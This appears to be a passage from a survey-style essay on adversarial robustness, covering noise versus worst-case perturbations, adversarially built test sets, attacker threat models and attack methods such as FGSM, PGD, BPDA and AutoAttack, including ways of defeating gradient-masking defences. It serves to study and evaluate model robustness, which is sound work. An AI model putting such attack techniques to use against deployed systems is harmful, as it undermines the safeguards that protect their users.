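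One of their examples is a photograph of a panda. At $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". A typical noisy copy was about 31 away from the photograph, but the formula put the nearest poodle error at a distance of only 0.246. This was a decent estimate, since the search found one at 0.189. When they let the search look for any wrong class, it found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

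Ford and colleagues also plotted flat slices through the space of images. In the panda slice, the poodle error they found with noise and the one they found with an attack belong to a single connected region with a nearly straight edge, rather than being independent errors scattered through the neighbourhood. Random noise occasionally lands in this region, while an attack searches for the point in it nearest to the original image.

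A theorem about noisy images holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary puts errors as far away as the theorem allows. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a related bound for every possible model on a simple synthetic dataset, and the networks they trained came close to it. Neither result shows that a clean photograph must have an error nearby. Ford and colleagues also found an exception, in which adversarial training on MNIST made a network more robust to small chosen changes but no better on noisy images.

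### Large random changes and small chosen ones

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call this combination the "paradox of apparent stability" in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, and reproduce it with a simple model of two classes. The points in each class fill a ball of radius 1. The centres of the balls are only 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap almost completely. A flat boundary halfway between the centres separates the classes.

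This classifier would be useless in two or three dimensions, but in 10,000 dimensions, with points spread evenly through each ball, it misclassifies fewer than two points in a million. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost all of each class lies about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side. The same geometry makes the classifier stable under noise but extremely vulnerable to chosen changes. By the same bounds, a chosen change of length 0.1 is enough to flip all but about two points in a million, whereas a random change of up to that length causes an error at most about three times in 100,000.

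In the journal version, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) add a theorem about a single image near a flat boundary. If a random change may be up to $c$ times as long as the shortest successful one, and every change within that length is equally likely, then

$$P(\text{error}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{c^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and random changes up to twice as long, the bound is below $10^{-192}$.

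They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems and trained a network on each. Median test accuracy was 95.8%, and a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, with lengths set relative to the smallest successful attack they had found for that image. When the random changes were up to twice as long as that attack, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error on 0.17% of the vulnerable images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 40.6% at ten times.

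That last figure is far too high for a flat boundary. At ten times the length, the bound gives each random change at most a one in ten million chance of causing an error, so 2,000 tries should almost never produce one. The attack may have missed the nearest errors. If these were a little over 60% as far away as the ones it found, a flat boundary would produce roughly the observed rate. The boundaries may also curve towards the images. Either way, random changes had to be many times longer than the attack's changes before they caused errors with any frequency.

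The contrast was even sharper for larger pictures. A pre-trained ImageNet network was vulnerable on 94.2% of images, and random changes up to ten times as long caused errors on only 2.5% of those. One would expect the contrast to grow with picture size, since random changes spread over more pixels cancel out more.

### Random and worst-case scores on the same networks

Many researchers who study probabilistic robustness regard it as a more practical measure than worst-case accuracy. Zhang and colleagues built PRBench to compare training methods on both measures. It covers 229 networks and seven image datasets. Three of the CIFAR-10 results, all for the same network design and a limit of about 8/255, show how little one score reveals about the other:

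| Training method | Standard accuracy | Correct on random variants | Worst-case accuracy (AutoAttack) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| Random noise added to the training images | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The random-variant column counts only images that the network classified correctly before perturbation. Of those images, the adversarially trained network still classifies about 55% correctly under AutoAttack. Its accuracy is half a percentage point higher than the noise-trained network's on random variants and 46 points higher in the worst case.

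The networks differ more under larger random changes. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to 0.12, or about 31 steps of brightness, the ordinary network was right on 47.1% of random variants and the adversarially trained one on 94.9%. The flat-boundary picture explains this well, because larger noise reaches boundaries that smaller noise misses.

Adversarial training improved both accuracy on random variants and worst-case accuracy, although it lowered standard accuracy by 11 points in this case. Training on random noise improved accuracy on random variants but left worst-case accuracy near zero across the datasets and designs in PRBench. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random changes. Someone who mainly cares about standard accuracy and ordinary noise could reasonably disagree, since the noise-trained network lost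 less than one point of standard accuracy.

### Repeated easy questions

The newest language models also have difficulty getting from "nearly all" correct to "all" correct, even on sets of questions far smaller than any of these neighbourhoods. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

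The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Weaker models lost much more, and one was consistently right on only 18.6% of families.

A few errors are enough to produce a fall like the one among the top five. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently, it gets four in a row right about 89% of the time.

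However, the exam is not an adversarial perturbation test. Its variants were not found by attacking the model being scored, and changing the objects or layout can change the correct answer, whereas all inputs in a neighbourhood must have the same correct answer. The choice of questions was somewhat adversarial, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also required that the question be easy for people and that a failure look absurd. A search aimed at a particular model could well push the 86% score lower.

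### Does the size of the neighbourhood make failure unsurprising?

One might object that the success of these attacks needs no explanation. A film review can have $10^{31}$ variants, and no system is perfect, so any system will get some of them wrong.

This is a correct criticism of step 3, because high average accuracy was never a reason to expect perfection on a huge set. But size alone does not produce errors. The result depends on whether the model treats the variants in the set as equivalent. For example, a sentence with 100 letters has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, versions that differ only in which letters are capitals. A program that converts text to lower case before classifying it gives the same answer to all of them, so if it is right on one, it is right on all.

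Models also fail in smaller neighbourhoods. Under the rules that Pruthi and colleagues used, a sentence with ten long words has at most a few thousand one-typo variants, yet one typo was enough to make BERT misclassify about half of the sentences it had classified correctly. All four kinds of model they tested lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. Jia cites the BERT result as a sign of extreme sensitivity to typos. The result does not fully answer the objection, because a low error rate per variant can still cause failures on many sentences. If each sentence had 2,500 variants and errors were independent, an error rate of about one in 3,600 would be enough to break half the sentences.

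The ease of finding the errors is harder to square with the objection. If they were isolated accidents in an enormous set, an attacker would need a great many tries to hit one. Goodfellow and colleagues needed a single calculated step per digit. They also point out that different networks, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. Sutton and colleagues prove something similar for their two-ball model: in high dimensions, a change that pushes one point clearly across the boundary will push almost any other point of the same class across too. Independent accidents would not repeat themselves like this. (Why training leaves such regular errors in place is a separate question.)

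Jia expects better of a language model because of systematicity, an idea taken from a 1988 work by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Systematicity means that the ability to understand one sentence is tied to the ability to understand others. Anyone who understands "John likes the dog" also understands "The dog likes John", since both use the same words and the same rules for combining them. Jia treats synonym swaps as a very basic test of this. A model that classifies a sentence correctly should still be right when a familiar word is replaced with another familiar word that means nearly the same. Jia calls robustness to small label-preserving changes a "fairly modest goal".

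Systematicity also explains why step 1 of the original argument is so easy to believe. Nobody has read $10^{31}$ versions of a film review, but people are confident that they would find them all easy because they know what the words mean. Someone who knows that "film" and "movie" mean the same thing doesn't need to check every sentence that contains them. As Jia notes, users tend to trust models in the same way, assuming that a model that gets one example right will get very similar ones right.

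Jia acknowledges that word swaps test systematicity only in a very restricted sense. The argument applies only to words the model knows, so an error on a rare synonym might reflect a gap in vocabulary. People also misread text, and nobody has run a comparable search for the variants that would fool a particular reader. The case is simpler for photographs, because a person who cannot see a change has no reason to give a different answer.

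Failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks understanding when they are common. A model that failed on one review in a hundred might have a few odd gaps. The IMDB networks failed on more than nine in ten reviews under synonym swaps, which is much better evidence that their high standard accuracy did not come from knowing which words mean the same thing.

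## Other meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers also call several other tests adversarial, and a low score on those can mean something different from low worst-case accuracy. A model scored 0% on one well-known test set because the researchers had kept only questions that the model got wrong.

Meanings of "adversarial" can differ in what the adversary may change, whether the adversary's choices depend on the model being scored, whether each item is easy for a person, and what a failure shows.

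| Test | What may change | Chosen for the model being scored? | Easy for a person? | What a failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation test | The input, within rules fixed in advance | Yes | Yes, if the changes preserve the label | An error on a trivial variant of the input |
| Questions written to defeat a model | Anything the task allows | Only if the writers faced that model | Usually | A gap in ability that people can find |
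| Filtered test set | Little or nothing, since testers mostly select existing items | Only if that model was the filter | Usually | A weakness shared with the filter model |
| Distracting sentence | One sentence added to a passage | Yes in the main version, no in a simpler one | Nearly always | Reliance on matching words |
| Unrestricted input | Everything | Yes | Only if judges screen the inputs | An error somewhere |

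### One film review under three attacks

In the earlier example, the positive review "The film was a delight" has a neighbourhood of four sentences when the permitted synonyms are "movie" and "joy". The tester can write them down before seeing any model, and a model passes if it classifies all four as positive. A real review may have $10^{31}$ variants, too many to write down, but the rules still determine which texts belong to the set and what the correct label is.

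Now suppose the tester pays people to rewrite the review until the model gets it wrong. One of them tries "The film was a delight to switch off". This is clearly negative, but a model that relies heavily on the word "delight" may classify it as positive. The rewrite has changed the correct label, so someone has to read the new sentence and label it. The tester can save the sentences that the model got wrong as a test set. A later model might get all of them right, but the set only covers what these writers thought of, and other writers would have thought of different sentences.

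An unrestricted attack can use any text. Jia describes a 2019 experiment by Wallace and colleagues in which putting the words "zoning tapping fiennes" before a positive review reliably changed a model's answer to negative. Most people would probably still call "zoning tapping fiennes the film was a delight" positive, though some might say it isn't a proper review. The attacker could also submit a review that two careful readers would label differently. "Correct on every input" has no clear meaning here until someone decides which texts have a correct label, and nobody can list those texts in advance.

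So only the synonym attack has a fixed set of inputs on which 100% accuracy is a well-defined target. This is possible because a person labels the original and every input close enough to it gets the same label, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They add that models are difficult to evaluate automatically on the rest of the input space.

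### Questions written to defeat a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the same task as SNLI, which is to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave each writer a passage and a target label, and asked for a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model misclassified the sentence, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties.

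One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer added that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model classified it as neither implied nor contradicted.

The test set contains only confirmed errors of this kind, so the first-round model, a version of BERT, scores 0% on the first-round questions. The same model scored 91.3% on SNLI. RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 47.6% on the first-round questions after training on the same data.

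The writers' success rate is more informative than the 0%. In the first round, about 18% of the sentences they wrote were confirmed model errors. The rate fell to between 8% and 9% in the next two rounds, against stronger models. These rates are not comparable with the results of typo or synonym searches, because a person tries a handful of sentences but can use anything they know about language, while a program may try thousands of variants of one narrow type.

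*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a web platform for collecting such examples, aims to find inputs that a model misclassifies and another person does not. For sentiment, some workers wrote original sentences and others edited a sentence from a real review. Editing worked better because the results were more varied and the workers generally made substantial changes, most of which a perturbation test would forbid.

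Kiela and colleagues justify the adversarial design by saying that the worst case is much more interesting than the average one. This is a fair reason to recruit people who try hard, but the worst example someone thinks of in a few minutes is not a minimum over a defined set, and a better writer might find a worse one.

Questions written this way can be hard for people too. In one example from Nie and colleagues, a passage contrasts melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The writer's sentence said that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat. One of the three checkers did not agree that this contradicted the passage. Kiela and colleagues report that in a similar reading comprehension project, people's scores fell as the researchers used stronger models as targets.

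*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) points to a further problem, which is that a test set written to fool one model may not compare models fairly. The results of Nie and colleagues are an example. RoBERTa did better than BERT on ordinary test sets, with 92.6% against 91.3% on SNLI. But the writers in the third round were trying to fool RoBERTa models, and on their questions a RoBERTa trained only on ordinary data scored 22.1%, while BERT with the same training scored 28.8%. Guessing would give 33%. The order of the two models depends on which one the writers were trying to fool. A perturbation test avoids this bias by running a new search against each model, although the searches may not work equally well on all of them.

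### Filtering for what a model gets wrong

A tester can also collect hard examples without writing or altering anything. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a set of photographs called ImageNet-A by downloading pictures of 200 kinds of object and deleting those that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, classified correctly. They then picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, limiting the number of errors of the same type reduced these to 1,452, and they chose 80.

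The finished set has 7,500 unmodified photographs. DenseNet-121, a classifier that played no part in the filtering, got about 2% of them right. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard pictures of the same 200 classes. So the photographs expose weaknesses that DenseNet-121 shares with the network used for filtering, such as using the background to guess the object. For example, classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

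The filter had already removed about 89% of the dragonflies as too easy, so the 2% doesn't measure how the classifier does on photographs in general. It also doesn't measure accuracy in a neighbourhood around each photograph, because each photograph counts once, as in standard accuracy. An attack could probably lower the score further. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right.

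They also found that adversarial training, which means training on worst-case pixel changes, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A. This training is currently the obvious way to improve a perturbation score, so the result is good evidence that the two tests measure different abilities.

Filtering for text often starts with multiple-choice questions. *SWAG* (2018) introduced the method for a dataset in which a model picks the right ending for a described situation. A program replaces wrong endings that a classifier easily rejects with ones that are more likely to fool it, then repeats this on a new random split of the data. For *HellaSwag* (2019), people also removed wrong endings that seemed realistic, since a question with two plausible endings would be unfair. The filter in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) only removes items, targeting questions that models can answer from accidental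 patterns in the data without the ability that the dataset is supposed to test.

### Distracting sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to a passage from SQuAD and left the question unchanged. SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph.

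One paragraph describes Nikola Tesla leaving for Prague in 1880, and the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The program changes the name and date in the question, which gives "What city did Tadakatsu move to in 1881?" It then picks a fake answer of the right type, Chicago, and combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar to produce "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Other workers reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer. Up to five sentences remain for each question, and the program uses the one that leads to the model's worst answer.

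A person can see that a sentence about Tadakatsu doesn't answer a question about Tesla, but the model in the example took its answer, "Chicago", from that sentence. When such sentences were added, the average F1 of sixteen published models, a score that gives partial credit for partly correct answers, fell from 75% to 36%. Jia later found that the score of a newer model based on BERT fell from 92% to 61%.

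This resembles a perturbation test in form. Once the workers have approved the sentences, each question has a short fixed list of altered passages, all with the same correct answer, and the model's worst result counts. But distractors expose the opposite mistake from synonyms, and a model could overcome either one without overcoming the other. Jia and Liang call it oversensitivity when a model changes its answer because of a synonym that preserves the meaning, and overstability when a distractor leads it to treat two sentences with different meanings as equivalent.

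The distractors also work without any search. In a simpler version, Jia and Liang picked one of the approved sentences at random, without consulting the model. The average F1 across their sixteen results was about 47%, so roughly three quarters of the drop remained. The reading models therefore had a fault that showed up in the average case as well as the worst case. By contrast, random pixel changes of up to 8/255 hardly affect an ordinary image classifier whose accuracy falls to 0% under attack.

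A third version dropped the grammar requirement and searched for any ten words that would mislead the model. Average F1 across four models fell from 75.7% to 6.7%. No one checked whether these word sequences conflicted with the true answer, but in practice they were gibberish.

People did well despite the distractors, but their score depends on the scoring rule. For each passage, Jia and Liang took a majority vote of three readers. The readers' F1 was 92.6% on the original passages, 89.2% with one random distractor, and 79.5% when only the worst result over up to five distractors counted. Most of that last drop comes from counting only the worst result, rather than from the distractors themselves. Someone who is right 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would be right on all five of five readings only 68% of the time. A model's worst-case score should therefore be compared with a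 human score computed by the same rule, because an ordinary human average is too high a standard.

### Inputs with no limit

In Alan Turing's test, an interrogator questions a hidden partner to find out whether it is a person or a machine, and may ask about anything. Jia argues that the interrogator's hostility is useful because someone who wants to expose the machine will ask questions hard and varied enough to find its weaknesses. In many modern "Turing tests", people only guess whether a finished text came from a computer. Jia considers passing these tests much weaker evidence of intelligence, because nobody is choosing questions to expose the machine.

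The imitation game doesn't lend itself to a percentage score, because the interrogator judges whether the whole conversation seems human and individual questions have no correct label. Jia adds that the game gives no practical guidance on which hard questions to study first, and in 2020 called it unrealistic to expect the models of the time to handle every question. With synonym swaps, Jia deliberately fell back on what the thesis calls "the simplest tests of competence".

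In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) tried to make unlimited attacks measurable by choosing a very simple task. They proposed a contest in which a model must decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any picture. They break the defence if they find even one picture that every human judge agrees clearly shows one of the two and that the model confidently labels as the other.

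The model may also abstain, even on every picture an attacker sends. To stop it from abstaining on everything, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. Under worst-case accuracy as defined here, abstaining would count as a failure.

The contest's goal, no confident errors on any unambiguous picture, is at least as strict as 100% worst-case accuracy. But people have to judge whether each submission counts, so Brown and colleagues limited each team to ten attacks a day. Their main prize was for the first defence to survive 90 days. Survival would show that the attackers who took part had failed, but a new attacker could still succeed later.

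### Adversaries in training, and other uses

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples that a model learns from, which can damage the model before anyone tests it. Jia separates this from adversarial perturbations because the test inputs may be ordinary.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. One generates artificial images or text, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator improves by producing output that the other network classifies as real. That classifier exists only to train the generator, whereas the classifier attacked in a perturbation test performs the task people care about.

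Domain-adversarial training is similar. Suppose engineers have labelled film reviews but want a model that also works on reviews of kitchen appliances. They train it to classify the film reviews correctly and to keep a second classifier from identifying which source a text came from. If the second classifier fails, the model is more likely to be using features common to both sources. Neither method tests whether a model stays accurate when its input changes slightly. Domain-adversarial training is also not a form of the adversarial training described earlier.

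Researchers also use "adversarial" for prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules. In this case, failure means giving a forbidden answer rather than a wrong label.

### Do real attackers keep to small changes?

In computer security, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues use this definition, which does not require the change to be small. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations and objected that the rules seldom matched any real threat. They list five degrees of freedom an attacker might have:

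- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways nobody can detect. They could not find a convincing real case that required this.
- **Content-preserving change.** Someone illegally streaming a boxing match may crop or otherwise alter the video, since viewers will tolerate visible changes.
- **Non-suspicious input.** A banned visitor may wear any disguise that guards take for an ordinary face.
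- **Content-constrained input.** A spammer may write any message that still delivers the advertisement.
- **No constraint.** A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone may show its camera anything.

Papers on small perturbations often mention an altered stop sign that a self-driving car fails to recognise. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could just knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

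They also tested a network that resisted pixel changes of up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the MNIST digits. An attack that changed only the background, by any amount, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across the digit also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. The digits stayed readable in both cases.

If a model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, an attacker may not need to alter anything and can simply submit inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that reduce standard accuracy make this easier. With the PRBench network described earlier that has 94.85% standard accuracy, an attacker who submits unmodified photographs needs about 19 tries on average to find an error. With the adversarially trained network, which has 83.83% standard accuracy, the attacker needs about six.

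Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others on this point and wrote a separate passage. What matters for security, in Goodfellow's view, is whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and designers should weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often they expect an attacker. For the same two PRBench networks, suppose a share $s$ of inputs comes from an attacker who keeps to the 8/255 limit. The adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall if

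$$83.83(1-s) + 46.34s > 94.85(1-s),$$

which means that $s$ must exceed about 19%. That is a lot of attackers for most applications, though a spam filter might well meet them that often.

The objection is weaker for text than for images because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, spammers do misspell words to get past filters. Jia suggests that resisting typos and synonyms at least makes such attackers' work harder. But real spammers don't limit themselves to one typo per word.

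The best reply to the objection is that a small neighbourhood is a minimum test. If an attacker can make every change in $N(x)$ and more, accuracy against that attacker cannot exceed worst-case accuracy on $N(x)$, because a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. A network that scores poorly on $N(x)$ will therefore also score poorly against that attacker, though a perfect score doesn't guarantee accuracy on changes outside $N(x)$. This argument holds only if the attacker can make every change in $N(x)$. Someone holding a printed sign in front of a camera can't set each pixel separately, so a network might do poorly on $N(x)$ and still withstand that attack.

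Some reasons to run the test have nothing to do with attackers. Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance, since small changes can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. Gilmer and colleagues accept this kind of reason but object to papers that claim to improve security, and they suggest presenting the work as a contribution to machine learning instead.

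Rando, Zhang and colleagues also defend small, exact problems in *Position* (2025; ICML 2026). They argue that adversarial research on large language models is making no progress, and warn that another decade of work may produce little. In their view, pixel limits were necessary for real security, though never sufficient, and let researchers compare methods. Researchers studying language models almost always allow any input, so success depends on someone's judgement of whether an answer is harmful. People also often find stronger attacks than automated search does, so nobody knows how close a test has come to the worst case.

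Rando and colleagues also describe the opposing view that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones, which are messier but more relevant. Another common reply is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved.

I find their case convincing that exact problems are useful for measuring progress, but I'm less convinced that solving them will lead to security. They argue that a field which can't solve a carefully limited problem has little hope of solving a vaguer one. That may be right, but solving the limited problem might not help much with the vaguer one. The digit network that resisted small pixel changes failed completely when the background changed, and adversarial training made classifiers worse on ImageNet-A.

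For language models, few researchers have tried the limited version. Rando and colleagues mention bounded changes to a sentence as one possible toy problem, and say the field has largely avoided such limits. The recent typo studies are consistent with this, since most make small changes at random instead of searching for the worst ones.

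## How worst-case accuracy is estimated

The neighbourhood of a single CIFAR-10 photograph contains far too many images to find the minimum by running the network on each one. Some exact methods don't check every image, but they don't scale to large networks. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

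Testers therefore look for an upper and a lower bound. If an attack finds one misclassified variant, the model has failed on that example. If the attack finds none, the example counts as a success, although the search may have missed an error. Accuracy under attack can therefore be too high but not too low. A certificate proves that a neighbourhood contains no error. The methods that look for such proofs often fail even when there is no error, so certified accuracy can be too low but not too high:

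$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which testers have found no error but have no proof that the model is correct throughout the neighbourhood. Testers can avoid this gap only when the neighbourhood is small enough to check every input in it, as when each sentence may contain only one typo.

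### Following the gradient

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what the attacks do. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

ReLU, a standard part of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's margin is its score for the correct class minus its score for the other class, so the network is right whenever the margin is positive. In this example, the margin is $h_1 - 0.5h_2$. The original input is $(1, 0)$, where the margin is 0.5, and the attacker may change each number in the input by up to 0.1.

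The fast gradient sign method is the single calculated step that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the MNIST digits:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)\big).$$

The loss $L$ rises as the model becomes less confident in the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss changes with each input value. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and changes every input value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

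Near $(1, 0)$, the tiny network's margin is $0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2$, so the attacker lowers $x_1$ to 0.9 and raises $x_2$ to 0.1. This reduces the margin to 0.3, and the network still gives the right answer. Both hidden units stay positive throughout this neighbourhood, so the formula holds everywhere in it and 0.3 is the true minimum. In larger networks, units switch on and off within the neighbourhood, so the slopes at the original input may no longer be correct after a full step.

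Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_{N(x)}\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y; \theta)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection $P_{N(x)}$ moves the result to the nearest permitted input. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the projection clips each value to its permitted range. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 and may go up to 128. Two steps of 3 raise it to 126. A third would raise it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128.

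PGD often starts from a random point in the neighbourhood, and testers may repeat it from several random points. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) describes PGD as the standard reference attack for $\ell_\infty$ neighbourhoods. It attributes this status to Madry and colleagues' argument that PGD with random restarts is close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

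### Searching among words

Gradients help much less with text, so attackers usually search among the permitted words directly. A greedy search, like the one Pruthi and colleagues used for two typos, takes little compute but misses pairs of swaps that cause an error only in combination.

The genetic algorithm that Jia and colleagues ran on IMDB can find some of these pairs, because a new version of a review may combine swaps from two earlier ones. It keeps 60 versions at a time and runs for 40 rounds, so it tries about 2,400 versions, a tiny fraction of a typical review's neighbourhood.

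### Gradients that mislead the search

A gradient attack can fail because the gradient is useless, even when there are errors close by. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways in which defences cause this, and found a way around each:

- A defence may contain a step with no usable slope. If it rounds pixel values to a few levels, a tiny change usually has no effect on the result, so the gradient is zero. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but calculates the gradient as if the rounding had left the input unchanged. More generally, the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation for the awkward step, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
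- A defence may add randomness, so that the gradient from a single run is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- A defence may process the input through a long loop of calculations, which makes the gradient vanish or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on misleading gradients. Its attacks, which kept to the limits under which each defence had claimed robustness, defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Five of the seven ended with accuracy of 5% or less. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the better known still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under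 the paper's attacks.

The same paper lists five warning signs: single-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, random sampling finds errors that a gradient search missed, a larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful, or an attack with no limit doesn't always succeed. The plain grey rectangle, which is in every neighbourhood once the limit reaches 128/255, shows why the last is a warning sign. A CIFAR-10 classifier gives that rectangle one label, which is wrong for 90% of the test images, so an attack at that limit or above that fails on more than 10% of the images must have missed errors.

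These signs can expose a bad evaluation, but their absence doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat a defence with none of the five signs as free of misleading gradients, although the signs don't cover every case.

### AutoAttack

PGD can also fail because of how testers set it up. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify a fixed step size and the usual loss function as two common causes.

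Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the whole neighbourhood. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far. The tester chooses only the number of steps.

The usual loss function is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. If $p_y$ is almost exactly 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers but pushes $p_y$ towards 1, so the network can look robust merely because its scores are large. Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with a ratio:

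$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the ones before:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
2. Auto-PGD with a version of the ratio loss that aims at one wrong class at a time, for up to nine classes.
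3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
4. Square Attack, which ignores gradients, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The attacks differ because each fails badly on some networks. These are results for four CIFAR-10 networks, at limits of 8/255 or very slightly less:

| Defence | Standard accuracy | Originally reported under attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
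| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets (2019) | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularisation (2020) | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

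The cross-entropy attack found few errors in the level-sets network because the network's scores were so large, and dividing them by a constant was enough to make the attack work. FAB found no errors in the k-winners-take-all network, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found errors on most inputs. On the Jacobian network, Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks.

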